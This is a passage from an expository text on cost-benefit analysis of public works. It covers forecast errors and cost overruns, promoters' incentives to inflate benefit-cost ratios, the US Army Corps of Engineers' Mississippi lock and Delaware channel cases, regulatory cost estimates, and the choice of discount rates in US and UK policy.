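Välilä is right that forecast errors alone cannot prove that projects destroyed value. But funding a project with a positive value can still misallocate resources if the agency turned down a better one. He adds that engineers forecast cost and demand for design and budgeting whether or not anyone does a cost-benefit analysis, so the errors do not discredit the method. That is a fair defence of the method's calculations, but an analysis that uses those forecasts includes their errors.

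Awojobi and Jenkins (2015), in *Were the Hydro Dams Financed by the World Bank*, studied 58 dams that the Bank helped to finance between 1976 and 2005. After adjusting for inflation, the dams cost 27% more than estimated, and 78% of them exceeded their cost estimates. They valued the electricity at what it would have cost to build and run oil-fired plants instead. The portfolio's economic rate of return was 14.3% at the actual costs, compared with 20.1% at the estimated costs, and the benefits were worth about 1.5 times the actual costs at a 10% discount rate. In the journal version, the return was over 17%.

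The size of a dam's cost overrun was a poor indicator of its value. Latin American dams overran by 54% and Asian ones by 7.7%, yet they had similar returns, of 14.4% and 15.0%, because the Latin American projects had started with a much wider margin of expected benefits over costs. Bhutan's Chukha dam cost 175% more than estimated, but a later evaluation put its net present value at over $4.7 billion on an investment of $403 million.

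The portfolio had a healthy net gain overall, but many of its dams were poor choices. At a 10% discount rate and actual costs, 28 of the 58 dams had a negative net present value, including 10 of the 13 in Africa. Only 16 of the 58 would have had one at the estimated costs. Dams in Latin America and Asia supplied about 86% of the portfolio's net gain. If the Bank had known the true costs, it could have spent the money for the weaker dams better, at least if electricity was the only benefit that counted.

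Awojobi and Jenkins took each dam's output to be what the Bank had forecast, so their study can show optimism about cost but not about use. They left out benefits from irrigation, flood control and lower carbon emissions, which makes their estimated returns too low, and continuing environmental costs, which makes them too high. The returns would also be lower wherever the real alternative to a dam was cheaper than oil.

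The Bank's cost forecasts did not improve with practice. Dams completed before 1987 overran their cost forecasts by 21.5%, and later ones by 39.3%, while the allowance for unforeseen physical costs stayed at about 10% of the estimate in both periods. Delays fell from 20% to 14% of planned construction time.

### Where an overrun begins

The 27% overrun for the World Bank dams compares real costs with an estimate that already included an allowance for unforeseen work. Without that allowance, the overrun is 37%, and with inflation it is 59%. Awojobi and Jenkins also leave out the cost of design changes made during construction. Choices like these are one reason their figure is so far below the 96% that Flyvbjerg and Bester give for dams.

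Researchers have argued most fiercely about which forecast to compare with the actual results. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues use the forecast made at the time of the decision to build. They follow Don Pickrell, whose 1990 study compared forecast and actual results for ten American rail transit projects. Pickrell reasoned that later forecasts could not have influenced the choice, because they come after officials have committed themselves.

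Peter Love, who studies construction at Curtin University in Australia, and several co-authors prefer to measure cost overruns from the award of the construction contract. They argue that the design is often little more than a concept when officials decide to build. Owners then add requirements and engineers survey the ground, so the project that goes to contract may differ a good deal from the one that officials approved. In their view, comparing the first estimate with the final cost means comparing two different projects and treating what is partly a change of plan as a forecasting error. Overruns measured from contract award are usually much smaller. Love and his co-authors attribute them to changes in scope, mistakes in design documents and work that contractors have to redo, and argue that one cannot tell from a gap between forecast and outcome whether planners were optimistic or dishonest.

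Suppose officials approve the example road at 100, the contract price is 125 and the final cost is 143. Flyvbjerg would record an overrun of 43% and Love one of 14%. Both are correct, but the 14% reflects how well the ministry and its contractor managed the construction. The 43% is the figure that matters for allocation, because it measures how wrong the ratio was when the ministry chose this road over another.

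Love's objection still applies where a change of plan brings extra benefits. If the additional 25 at the contract stage paid for a junction worth 35 to drivers, and neither the forecast nor the count of first-year traffic included the junction, the road's ratio would be 1.05, not 0.80. The cost overrun would then exaggerate the error in the appraisal, because it includes the cost of the junction but not its benefits.

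On causes, Flyvbjerg and Bester reply that changes in scope are themselves predictable. Projects change so regularly that a forecast that leaves no room for it is optimistic, and the change only reveals that optimism. They also say that some studies of overruns mix projects with different starting points and drop extreme cases without good reason. They call the result "junk science" and excluded data from such studies. Because the database is not freely accessible, as Välilä notes, outsiders cannot easily check how much that exclusion affects the averages.

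Choosing a starting point does not settle the argument about causes. The cost record looks the same whether an owner who adds a junction after approval had a new idea or knew all along that the road would not work without one.

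## Estimates prepared by people who want the project approved

Strategic misrepresentation is the deliberate distortion of estimates, as when an owner, to win approval, knowingly leaves a needed junction out of a plan. Only some promoters have a reason to do this, and a simple model shows which ones.

### A promoter facing a hurdle

Suppose a ministry approves every project with a reported benefit-cost ratio of at least 1.5. Approval is worth 18 to the promoter, in contracts, jobs or votes. Each 0.1 that the promoter adds to the true ratio costs the promoter 4, counting the work of making the figure plausible, the risk of exposure and any discomfort about doing it. Let q be the true ratio, h the hurdle, G the gain from approval and c the cost of inflating the ratio by a full 1.0 (here 40). The promoter inflates when

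q < h and c × (h − q) < G

and adds exactly h − q, because anything more costs extra and gains nothing. With these numbers, no promoter will add more than 0.45.

| True ratio | Reported ratio | Inflation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | Rejected |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.4 | Approved |
| 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.2 | Approved |
| 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 | Approved |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | Approved |

Strong projects pass without inflated estimates, and the project with a benefit-cost ratio of 0.9 is too far below the 1.5 hurdle for its promoter to gain by inflating. The promoters in between all report 1.5, so reported ratios should cluster at the hurdle, with a gap just below it. Real promoters cannot be sure what reviewers will accept, so they would add a margin, which would move the cluster slightly above the hurdle. Among approved projects, the worst has the most inflated estimate. If inflating were half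 as burdensome for the promoter, the project at 0.9 would also pass, and the ministry would fund a project whose benefits are less than its costs.

Development banks that require a minimum rate of return give applicants a reason to overstate net benefits, as do health services that judge a drug on its manufacturer's own analysis. A ministry that ranks projects within a fixed budget gives more applicants this reason, including those with strong projects, because nobody knows in advance which benefit-cost ratio will be high enough.

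Bunching does not prove dishonesty, because a promoter can also reach the hurdle by improving the project. Redesigning a road to raise its ratio from 1.3 to 1.5 produces the same pattern in the data as inventing the difference. In Sweden, Andersson, Hultkrantz and colleagues (2018) found that planners seem to trim investment costs without losing much of the benefit when they know that a project must undergo cost-benefit analysis, and that they do this less when the project is already profitable.

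A reviewer who knows the average inflation cannot correct the reports by subtracting it. The four approved projects in the table have reports that are 0.15 too high on average. If the ministry deducts 0.15 from every report, the honest promoter of the 1.6 project scores 1.45 and loses. The promoter of the 1.3 project, expecting the deduction, reports 1.65 at a cost of 14 and still wins. The deduction does deter the promoter of the 1.1 project, who would now have to add 0.55. But the ministry funds the 1.3 project and turns down the 1.6 project, unless the honest promoter learns to add 0.05.

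### When one government proposes and another pays

Approval is worth more to a promoter when somebody else bears the cost. De Rus and Socorro (2011), in *Infrastructure investment and incentives with supranational funding*, modelled a national politician who wants re-election and asks a body such as the European Commission to help pay for a project. The politician can hold down construction costs only by making an effort, and the funder can see neither that effort nor the lowest possible cost. They compared three ways of paying:

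- If the funder covers the project's whole loss, the politician makes no effort to control costs and lets people use the infrastructure free of charge, so too many use it.
- If the funder covers construction costs less net revenue, but not operating losses, the politician charges users the right price but still makes no effort on construction costs.
- If the funder pays a fixed sum, the country keeps whatever it saves, so the politician charges the right price and makes some effort, possibly as much as would be best for society.

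The European Union's main method at the time, the "funding gap", resembled the arrangement that covers construction costs less net revenue, except that the Union paid at most 80% of the gap. The country therefore had only a weak reason to economise.

The method of funding can change which version of the example road a country proposes. The narrow version costs 100 and brings benefits of 138.3, while the wide one costs 200 and brings 230, so society does better with the narrow road. Suppose that neither earns any revenue, that all the benefits go to the country building the road, and that the funder pays 80% of the cost. The country then pays 20 for the narrow road and gains 118.3, or pays 40 for the wide road and gains 190, so it will propose the wide one. With a fixed grant of 80, it would still gain 118.3 from the narrow road but only 110 from the wide one, which would cost it 120, so it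 would propose the narrow one.

Nobody in this example misreports anything, and De Rus and Socorro point out that checking results afterwards would not help, because the country may build exactly what it described. They distinguish this problem from the underestimated costs that Flyvbjerg studies. The Commission's budget was generally not a binding limit, so countries had no need to make their projects look cheap, and higher costs brought larger grants. Their argument is theoretical, but they cite an evaluation by the consultancy ECORYS of projects that the EU's Cohesion Fund supported between 1993 and 2002. ECORYS concluded that national governments had concentrated on committing the money on time and had given less attention to projects' economic priority. A fixed grant also has a drawback, since the Commission would lose its influence over which projects countries choose.

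### Moving the result without a false statement

A promoter who wants a higher ratio seldom needs to lie. The table shows how five choices an analyst might make affect the ratio for the example road, which costs 100 and brings benefits of 8 a year for 30 years.

| Choice | Sound ratio | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Leave planned repairs out of the comparison case | 0.86 | 1.38 |
| Leave out a cheaper alternative | 0.65 on the extra spending | 1.38 |
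| Count construction wages as a benefit | 1.38 | 1.78 |
| Add the rise in house prices to the time savings | 1.38 | 1.68 |
| Assume that traffic grows by 2% a year when it will stay flat | 1.38 | 1.77 |

In the first row, as in the earlier example, 3 of the 8 a year would have come anyway, this time from repairs the ministry had already planned.

Leaving out an alternative can make an analysis misleading even when every number in it is correct. Suppose better traffic signals would cost 20 and bring benefits of 5 a year, worth 86.5 today. The road would cost 80 more than the signals but add only 3 a year in benefits, worth 51.9 today. A minister who sees only the road's benefit-cost ratio of 1.38 would not learn that the signals offer most of the road's benefits for a fifth of its cost.

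Wages belong among the costs, because workers who build the road could have built something else. If 40 of the road's cost of 100 goes on wages, counting that 40 as a benefit cancels a real cost. The mistake is tempting because some of the wages may not be a real cost. If a quarter of the workers would otherwise have been idle, and their time had no other value, the road's true cost would be 90 and its benefit-cost ratio 1.54. Promoters who announce "jobs created" usually count all the workers, including those who would have had other work.

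House prices near the new road rise because buyers will pay for shorter journeys. If prices rise by 30 in total, that 30 is part of the time savings the analyst has already counted.

Growth rates are harder to judge, since nobody knows future traffic. Streetsblog USA's *4 ways road builders game the numbers to justify highways* (2016) reported that almost every American state transport department kept forecasting steady growth after the long-run trend shifted in about 2005. The site campaigns against road building, and habit could explain the forecasts as well as advocacy could. It repeats the forecasting specialist Robert Bain's advice to insist that forecasters disclose all their assumptions. An article in *TR News*, the magazine of the US Transportation Research Board, described similar methods for railways. A forecaster can raise a model's predicted ridership by assuming a jump in city-centre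 jobs or slow growth in car ownership.

Using both the 2% growth rate and the wages would raise the road's ratio to 2.17, above the 2.0 that earns the top economic rating in the American freight and highway programme.

Promoters have similar freedom when they estimate costs. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) describes "salami tactics", in which promoters reveal a project's components and risks one at a time to keep the total looking low for as long as possible. It also describes the 1987 share prospectus for the Channel Tunnel, which gave investors 10% as a reasonable allowance for unforeseen circumstances. The prospectus presented the best case as the likely one, and the tunnel cost twice its forecast.

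### Evidence of intent

Forecasters rarely admit to distorting their numbers, but some did so to Martin Wachs, a planning professor at the University of California, who in the 1980s interviewed officials, consultants and planners who had worked on American transit projects. According to Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, planners, engineers and economists told him in case after case that they had had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered a project's cost estimates and raised its passenger forecasts for an elected official who wanted it built. Wachs wrote that many forecasters found this duplicity deeply distressing. He suspected that the practice was nearly universal, but acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial, and his cases were too few to show how common it was.

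Later accounts agree with his. Local Transport Today's *Input data a key source of error in transport project forecasts* (2013) printed anonymous comments from forecasters. One said that clients respond to realistic numbers by suggesting a revision, and that their team had "even worked backwards". These comments show that the pressure exists, but not how common it is.

For *What Is a Forecast for?*, Voulgaris interviewed 13 professionals whose work together covered all 82 projects that opened between 1976 and 2016 with money from New Starts, the American federal programme for new transit lines. According to the American Planning Association's summary, the programme was short of money between 1990 and 2003, and forecasters had a motive to overestimate ridership to gain an advantage over other cities. Pickrell's *A Desire Named Streetcar* (1992) had blamed the same incentive for inflated forecasts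 in eight American cities, arguing that federal grants gave local officials little reason to be accurate.

Voulgaris also found that forecasts became more accurate over time. In her 2017 dissertation, she connected this to a shift in what people thought forecasts were for, from promoting a project, to making competition fair, to informing local decisions. Cost estimates improved partly because cities proposed more modest projects.

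The best-known argument that forecasters deceive relies on project outcomes instead of testimony. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl compared forecast and actual costs for 258 transport projects worth $90 billion. Costs exceeded the forecast in 86% of the projects, and the average overrun across all 258 was 28%. The researchers ruled out technical error because it should average out near zero and shrink as methods improve, but the data showed neither. They ruled out sincere optimism because it should fade as forecasters learn, but forecasts had not improved in 70 years. That left self-interest, and they concluded that lying best explained the pattern.

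The paper's elimination of other explanations is weaker than it looks. Eliasson and Fosgerau showed that selection alone can make errors one-sided. The argument that forecasters would learn from their mistakes assumes that they hear how their projects turned out, and many do not. The test for a trend used the 111 projects with a known decision year, and cost errors varied so much between projects that a modest improvement could easily have gone undetected. The paper acknowledged that it had not provided "final proof" and called for large-scale interviews about forecasters' intentions. *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2018) called its conclusions unfounded.

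In the 2002 data, cost overruns averaged 45% for rail and 20% for roads. One explanation, offered in the paper as speculation, is that the two face different incentives. Most American highway money reaches the states by formula, so a state department with a fixed budget wants accurate figures, whereas rail projects often have to win a vote or a competition. Rail could also be harder to estimate. Comparing projects of one type under different funding rules would separate the two explanations.

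Some forecasters defended low estimates as a public service, arguing that contractors will spend whatever the budget allows. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl reply that a low estimate also raises the project's benefit-cost ratio, so it may save money on a contract but lead to the wrong project being built.

Inflating a benefit-cost ratio helps a project only if decision-makers act on the ratio. Osland and Strand (2010) argue in *The Politics and Institutions of Project Approval* that Norwegian research does not support the claim that planners steer decisions with slanted figures, because politicians often neglect the planners' analyses. In Sweden, Andersson and colleagues found that a higher ratio made the transport agency more likely to propose a project, but that the rate of return was not correlated with inclusion in the final programme, which politicians decide. A Swedish promoter would therefore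 gain from inflating the ratio mainly when the agency is choosing which projects to propose.

### The same project, analysed by different people

Comparing several analyses of the same project removes the problem of selection. *Contradictory outcomes of cost-benefit analyses* (Bardal, 2020) does this for eight Norwegian public investments. Interested parties had commissioned separate appraisals of each project, and some reached quite different conclusions. Projects that attract many appraisals are probably unusually controversial, so these eight may overstate how much appraisals usually disagree.

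Analysts can also disagree without being biased. *Dissimilarities between the national cost/benefit models of road projects* evaluates one imaginary road with the official models of Norway, Sweden and Finland, using a common set of values. The results still depended heavily on the choice of model. Differences between promoters' and reviewers' analyses are therefore evidence of bias only if they usually favour the promoter.

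Norway requires outside consultants to review its largest public projects and make their own cost estimates. Odeck, Welde and Volden (2015) found that the consultants' estimates were more accurate than the authorities'. They also found that the reviews had reduced overruns by leading the authorities to overestimate systematically, not by making their estimates more accurate. One likely reason is that officials who expect reviewers to look for overruns are safer asking for too much. An overestimate makes a good project look worse and ties up money that another project could use.

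### The US Army Corps of Engineers

The US Army Corps of Engineers builds and maintains American river channels, harbours and flood defences. It has had to compare benefits with costs since 1936, and few organisations have done so for longer. But the Corps would have less work without new projects, and it depends on people who want them. A local sponsor, such as a port authority, shares the cost of a project, and Congress has to authorise it and vote the money.

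In 1993 the Corps began studying how to serve shipping on the upper Mississippi and Illinois rivers over the next 50 years. The main proposal was to double the length of seven locks. Towboats push long strings of barges, which crews have to split in two to get through the existing locks. The Environment Report's *Validity of Corps Study Questioned* gives the time for this as about 90 minutes, compared with 30 minutes for a string that fits.

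Donald Sweeney, a Corps economist, led the economic work. His model allowed for farmers selling grain to other buyers when queues at the locks make barges expensive. Some grain then goes elsewhere, traffic stops growing, and longer locks save less time than an analyst would expect by assuming that all the grain must go by river. His group found that the cost of longer locks far outweighed the benefits, even though, according to Big River Magazine, it predicted more than five times as much growth in barge traffic between 1992 and 1999 as actually occurred.

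The Corps removed Sweeney from the post in 1998. In February 2000 he filed a disclosure with the U.S. Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower complaints, alleging that officials had manipulated the analysis to justify improvements that could cost over a billion dollars. McLeod reported in the same magazine that three months later Sweeney's successor, Richard Manguno, told Senate investigators that the colonel commanding the district had directed him to change the economic data to justify the expansion.

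The Army's inspector general investigated, and the Office of Special Counsel released the findings that December. CBS News reported that senior officers had tried to reverse the $54 million study's preliminary conclusion by ordering changes they knew were mathematically flawed. The inspector general also found that shipping and agricultural companies had enjoyed improper access to the process. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Investigation Of Army Corps Finds System-wide Abuses, Industry Bias* highlighted the finding that a "Program Growth" initiative to enlarge the Corps' budget had put staff under great pressure to deliver projects. The Fund had helped Sweeney prepare his affidavit, but the inspector general had no such interest in the case. The Army admonished three officers.

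This is much stronger evidence of intent than any pattern of overruns, because investigators traced orders to named people. It also shows that experience can improve an organisation's analysis but cannot ensure that managers accept it. The Corps' own economists had produced a better model of demand, and their superiors overrode its results.

Experts from the National Academies reviewed the draft study. The Academies commended the Corps for attempting the first comprehensive model of grain use and exports in the region, and recommended improvements. The Corps restarted the study. In 2006 the Army's civilian head of the programme, John Paul Woodley, advised waiting for better information. A local editor told MPR News that Congress might pay for the locks even if the Pentagon judged the study invalid. Congress authorised seven new locks in the Water Resources Development Act of 2007.

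### Recalculating the Delaware

In 1998 the Corps estimated that deepening the Delaware River shipping channel from 40 to 45 feet would bring annual benefits of $40.1 million at an annual cost of $28.8 million, a ratio of 1.39. About 80% of the estimated benefits came from cheaper oil imports. *Delaware River Deepening Project* (2002), a review by Congress's auditors, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found credible support for annual benefits of only $13.3 million. Using the Corps' own cost estimate, that lowers the ratio to 0.46.

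| Source of error | Reduction in annual benefits | Main examples |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalculation | $8.6 million | Wrong growth rates; a computer error |
| Invalid assumptions | $9.4 million | Double-counted time savings; wrong distances |
| Outdated information | $8.8 million | Old oil forecasts; old unloading speeds |

Based on the data, the Corps should have assumed that West African oil traffic would grow by 5.8% a year to 2000 and 1.4% a year from 2001 to 2005, but it used 5.8% throughout. This made its traffic estimate for 2005 about 24% too high. Together with similar errors elsewhere, it overstated benefits by $4.4 million a year. Tankers too deep for the river transfer some oil to smaller vessels at its mouth, and a deeper channel would save them time. The Corps counted this saving at both ends of the voyage, though it occurs only at the destination. Its own model predicted that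 only 32 of 137 combinations of ship and route would need more than 40 feet of water, but the Corps claimed benefits for all 137. It also used different discount rates for coal and oil.

Of the 13 corrections that GAO quantified, 12 lowered the benefits, which would be surprising if careless errors were equally likely to overstate or understate benefits. Deliberate inflation would produce that pattern, but so would an analyst who rechecks only disappointing results, and GAO did not accuse anyone of dishonesty. The other errors and omissions were more mixed. The Corps had overestimated how much it would need to dredge, and it had ignored growing imports of iron and steel that might have added to the benefits.

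Nobody inside the Corps caught the mistakes. The Philadelphia district wrote the 1998 analysis and also did the technical review. The regional division checked that the paperwork was complete, and headquarters checked that the study followed policy. GAO found a $4.7 million discrepancy when it tried to reproduce the total, and the Corps could never fully explain it.

The Corps accepted the findings and paused projects it had not yet started. It finished a new analysis of the Delaware in 2004, and GAO later found that this had corrected many of the errors. By 2010, however, shipping had changed again, and GAO asked for another review. WHYY's *GAO to Army Corps* (2010) reported that the Corps agreed but kept working on the project in the meantime. GAO also found problems beyond the Delaware. In 2006 it told Congress that its reviews of four Corps projects and actions had generally found understated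 costs and overstated benefits. GAO had picked those cases for scrutiny, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate for the Corps as a whole.

The 2007 act that authorised the locks also changed how studies are reviewed. For large or controversial projects, a panel of outside experts now examines the economic, engineering and environmental analysis. Congress set the cost threshold for this review at $45 million and raised it to $200 million in 2014. The Corps must answer the panel in writing but can reject its advice. Corps policy also assigns technical review to people outside the district that wrote the study, which removes the flaw that GAO found in Philadelphia. A panel that judges methods may still miss a wrong growth rate in a spreadsheet, and neither kind of review limits what Congress may authorise.

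### Bias in the other direction

Promoters of public works gain from low cost estimates, while companies facing a new regulation gain from high ones, because a costly rule is easier to defeat. Regulators often rely on industry for cost figures. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared forecast and actual costs for 28 regulations, mostly American. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 and underestimated that of only 3.

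Estimates of the total cost of rules from the US environmental and workplace-safety agencies were too high mainly because the rules had less effect than regulators expected. This was partly because some firms did not comply. Exaggeration by industry was a poor explanation for most of the excess, since estimates of cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, were often accurate and about as likely to be too high as too low.

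Suppose regulators expect 1,000 factories to fit a filter costing 10, and only 700 do. The forecast cost of 10,000 is 43% above the actual 7,000, but the forecast benefits are also 43% too high, so the benefit-cost ratio is unaffected. An agency that corrected only the cost forecast would make the rule look better than it is.

Regulators did, however, consistently overestimate the unit costs of rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits. One important reason was that firms found cheaper methods that nobody had foreseen. Overestimating unit costs lowers the estimated benefit-cost ratio. If a rule's true ratio is 1.2 and its cost estimate is 30% too high, its estimated ratio is 0.92, and an agency that requires benefits to exceed costs would drop it.

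## The discount rate

Promoters rarely control the discount rate, but a wrong rate can still change which projects win funding, because the rate matters most for projects whose benefits arrive late.

The example road costs 100 and brings benefits of 8 a year for 30 years. A dam that also costs 100 might bring 5.5 a year for 100 years. At a discount rate of 3%, the dam has the higher benefit-cost ratio, 1.74 against 1.57. At 7%, the road has the higher ratio, 0.99 against 0.78. The two ratios are equal, at 1.42, when the rate is about 3.8%. The ranking changes because the dam's benefits in the 70 years after the road wears out make up 38% of its discounted total at 3% but only 13% at 7%. An agency with 100 to spend could therefore forecast both projects perfectly and still fund the wrong one because it used the wrong discount rate.

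### Two ways to set a public rate

One approach, the social opportunity cost of capital, sets the rate by what society gives up. If a factory earns 7 a year on each 100 invested, after inflation, society gains the whole 7, whether it goes to the owners or to the tax authorities. A public project that takes the factory's place should return at least as much:

r = return on private investment, before tax and after inflation

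The other approach, social time preference, sets the rate by how much less people value consumption later than consumption now. Its usual formula is the Ramsey rule, after the British mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + μg

Here δ is pure impatience, the rate at which people discount later wellbeing just because it is later, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and μ measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. With μ = 1, a person with twice the consumption gets half as much from an extra pound. If consumption grows by g a year, an extra pound in t years is worth (1 + g)^(−μt) as much as one today, and impatience multiplies that by (1 + δ)^(−t). Growth and impatience together reduce the value of an extra pound by about δ + μg a year.

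HM Treasury has used this approach since 2003. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), which the Treasury commissioned from two academics, lists the Treasury's values as 0.5% for δ, 1 for μ and 2% for g, plus 1% for the risk of catastrophe. Together they give a discount rate of 3.5%.

The two approaches would give the same rate if there were no taxes or risk. In practice a firm might have to earn 7% before tax to pay its savers 3% after tax. The right rate then depends on whether a project's money would otherwise have been invested or consumed, and economists have two ways of handling a mix of the two.

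Suppose a quarter of the money would otherwise have gone into investment. The weighted-average method blends the two rates in that proportion, 0.25 × 7% + 0.75 × 3%, to get 4%. At that rate the road has a slightly higher benefit-cost ratio than the dam, 1.38 against 1.35. The shadow-price method discounts the benefits at 3% and adjusts the cost for the lost investment. Each 1 of lost investment would have yielded 0.07 a year indefinitely, which is worth 0.07 ÷ 0.03, or 2.33, to people who discount at 3%. This raises the cost of either project from 100 to 133, and the dam then has the higher ratio, 1.30 against 1.18. Both calculations use the same facts, but the weighted average counts the lost investment against the dam again in each of its 100 years, while the shadow-price method counts it once.

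The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House agency that sets federal rules for cost-benefit analysis, has long preferred the shadow-price method in principle. The OMB recommended a rate based on private returns because the shadow-price method needs too much information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Discount Rates in the Economic Evaluation of U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Projects* (2016).

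### Why informed people disagree

Economists who favour the opportunity-cost rate argue that a low rate can harm the future generations it is meant to protect. Over 30 years, 100 invested at 7% grows to 761, while 100 invested at 3% grows to 243. A government that builds a dam returning 3% when 7% investments are available therefore leaves future generations with less. This argument assumes that somebody would make the 7% investment and reinvest the proceeds. If taxpayers would otherwise have spent the money on holidays, building the dam leaves future generations with more.

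Those who favour time preference reply that private returns are a poor guide to the value of public benefits. A return of 7% includes payment for risks that the public as a whole may bear more easily, and it is an average, whereas a new project displaces only the least profitable private investments. Investors also have finite lives, and people not yet born have no say in capital markets. A loss of $1 trillion in 200 years counts for $1.3 million today at a rate of 7%, compared with $19 billion at 2%.

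Some theorists think that δ in the Ramsey rule should be zero, because a person's wellbeing matters equally whenever that person lives. Freeman and Groom kept it at 0.5% and suggested also reporting the year-by-year undiscounted effects of projects that affect several generations, so that ministers can consider fairness separately.

They also think people exaggerate the difference between the two approaches. British government bonds of 10 to 40 years paid between 1.7% and 2.2% above inflation in June 2026, and their updated Ramsey calculation gave 1.875%. The remaining disagreement is mostly about risk. Market evidence suggested adding 1.9 percentage points for the average public project, while welfare theory suggested about 0.5. Freeman and Groom settled on 1, so even a careful estimate needs considerable judgement.

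### Mistaken rates and convenient ones

A discount rate can be wrong because its evidence is old. HM Treasury's 2% growth figure is the average for 1949 to 1999, and Freeman and Groom recommend 1.5%.

A discount rate can also be wrong because it treats inflation differently from the other figures. The Corps of Engineers estimates benefits in constant prices, but the law requires it to discount them at a rate based on Treasury bonds, whose yields include compensation for inflation. If the correct rate for the road is 4% and inflation is 2%, this mistake, even if unintentional, raises the rate to about 6.1% and lowers the road's benefit-cost ratio from 1.38 to 1.09.

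A convenient discount rate is one that officials or legislators choose because of the projects it will let through. Evidence of that motive has to come from what they said and did, because it can't be inferred from the rate alone. Such evidence is unusually good for American water policy.

From 1952 federal planners discounted water projects at roughly the interest rate that the Treasury paid on its long-term bonds. The rate was between 2.5% and 2.625% from 1957 to 1962 and reached 3.25% by 1968. It was an average of the rates fixed when the Treasury issued the bonds, so it lagged behind when borrowing costs rose. Low rates favoured dams, levees and canals, which cost a lot at the start and yield benefits for decades.

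Irving Fox and Orris Herfindahl, in *Attainment of Efficiency in Satisfying Demands for Water Resources* (1964), used higher discount rates to re-evaluate the Corps projects that Congress had authorised in 1962. They found that roughly a tenth would have failed the cost-benefit test at 4%, almost two-thirds at 6% and four-fifths at 8%. The case for the programme therefore depended on a rate that few private investors would have accepted, though the calculation does not show whether 2.625% or 8% was closer to the right rate.

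In December 1968 the Water Resources Council, a federal body that coordinated water planning, switched the discount rate to the current yield on long-term bonds. The rate jumped to 4.625% in 1969, and the council limited later changes to a quarter of a percentage point a year. It then proposed a much bigger increase. *Evaluating Federal Water Projects* (Cicchetti, Davis and colleagues, 1973) noted that the council recommended a rate of 7% for the next five years, although it put the return on displaced private activity at 10%. The stated reason for the lower rate was a political desire to transfer income to particular regions by subsidising water projects.

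Creedy (1972), in *Criteria for Water Resource Development*, gave a similar account of the budget office. He wrote that its experts thought 10% was right but proposed 7% for political reasons, because 10% would be "too much of a shock" to the water programmes. Many people feared that most projects would fail at the higher rates.

This rate was chosen for its result, even though it was higher than the one it would replace. Cicchetti and his colleagues objected that a low rate is also a bad way to help a poor region, because it subsidises water projects everywhere. Cutting the rate from 10% to 7% raises the example dam's ratio from 0.55 to 0.78 wherever the dam is. They proposed giving extra weight to benefits and costs in the favoured regions, or at least evaluating each project at both rates and publishing the difference to show the size of the subsidy.

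The council's final rules took effect in October 1973 with a rate of 6.875%. In March 1974 Congress restored the earlier formula by law, which cut the rate to 5.625%.

The same law protected older projects. Under the U.S. Code's *Regional or river basin plans and Federal water and related land resources projects*, a project that Congress had authorised before January 1969 could keep the 3.25% rate in force just before the 1968 reform until construction was complete. This applied only if its local partners had promised their share of the cost by the end of 1969. Congress reaffirmed the arrangement in 1977. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *EP 1165-2-1*, a digest of its policies, describes a further practice of keeping old rates once construction had been funded.

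If Congress had authorised the example dam in 1968, planners would have discounted it at 3.25% and reported a ratio of 1.62. An identical dam authorised in 1974 would have had a ratio of 0.97 and failed. A new scheme with the road's costs and benefits would have had a ratio of 1.15 and ranked well behind the old dam, although it does better than the dam at any common rate above 3.8%. Economists can defend both low and high rates, but no theory makes the value of time depend on when Congress authorised a project.

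Opponents of the Toltec Reservoir argued in *Johnston v. Davis* that a 3.25% discount rate gave an unrealistic value for the project and prevented a reasonable comparison with the alternatives. The judges started from the fact that Congress had specified the formula.

### Two rates for the same project

Planners of water projects still use the 1974 formula, which gave a discount rate of 8.875% in 1987 and 3.125% in 2016. By 2016 the executive branch was using a different rate, 7%, to decide which authorised projects to include in its budget request, and it left out most of those with a benefit-cost ratio below 2.5. In October 2024 the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Economic Guidance Memorandum, 25-01* still referred planners to separate instructions for the budget rate.

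According to the Congressional Research Service, a flood barrier at Cedar Rapids in Iowa had a benefit-cost ratio of 1.2 at the planning rate of 4.125% and 0.69 at 7%. The Corps would spend nearly all the money in the first five years, while the benefits would arrive over 50 years. A coastal scheme in New Jersey spreads its costs by adding fresh sand to the beaches every few years, and its ratio fell only from 2.3 at 3.5% to 1.9 at 7%. A high rate favours designs that postpone spending as well as those that bring benefits early.

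The Service compared benefit-cost ratios for 13 projects. Nine had ratios of at least 2.5 in the studies that supported authorisation, and six did at 7%. The discount rate does not explain all of that change. The study for raising Folsom Dam in California had used 6.875%, yet the project's ratio fell from 3.4 to 1.8 at 7%, so other estimates must also have changed.

Using 7% for every project makes the budget comparison fairer, but by then engineers have already chosen each design at the lower rate, which tends to favour a large and durable structure. A smaller version might have qualified for funding at 7%, but the Corps did not recommend it and Congress did not authorise it.

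### Rates in use today

American guidance on discount rates has changed twice in three years. In November 2023, OMB lowered its main rate for analysing regulations from 3% to 2%. Long-term Treasury securities had paid an average of 1.7% above consumer-price inflation over 30 years, and OMB added 0.3 points to convert to a different price index (*Circular A-4 Appendix*, 2023). The guidance also dropped the 7% rate that agencies had used alongside 3%. It accounted for lost investment through the shadow price of capital, according to *Circular A-4* (2025), an article on the revision. For effects after 2079, the rate fell gradually to 1.1% by 2164, according to the National Law Review.

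OMB withdrew the guidance on regulations in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version (*Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, 2025). OMB's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* confirms that agencies must again analyse regulations at both 3% and 7%. In *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025), dated 8 April, OMB also restored its 1992 circular on public spending, which sets a 7% rate for most federal programmes. The annual update issued in March (OMB, 2026) covers only leasing decisions and cost-effectiveness studies, so the 7% rate still applies, though water projects remain exempt.

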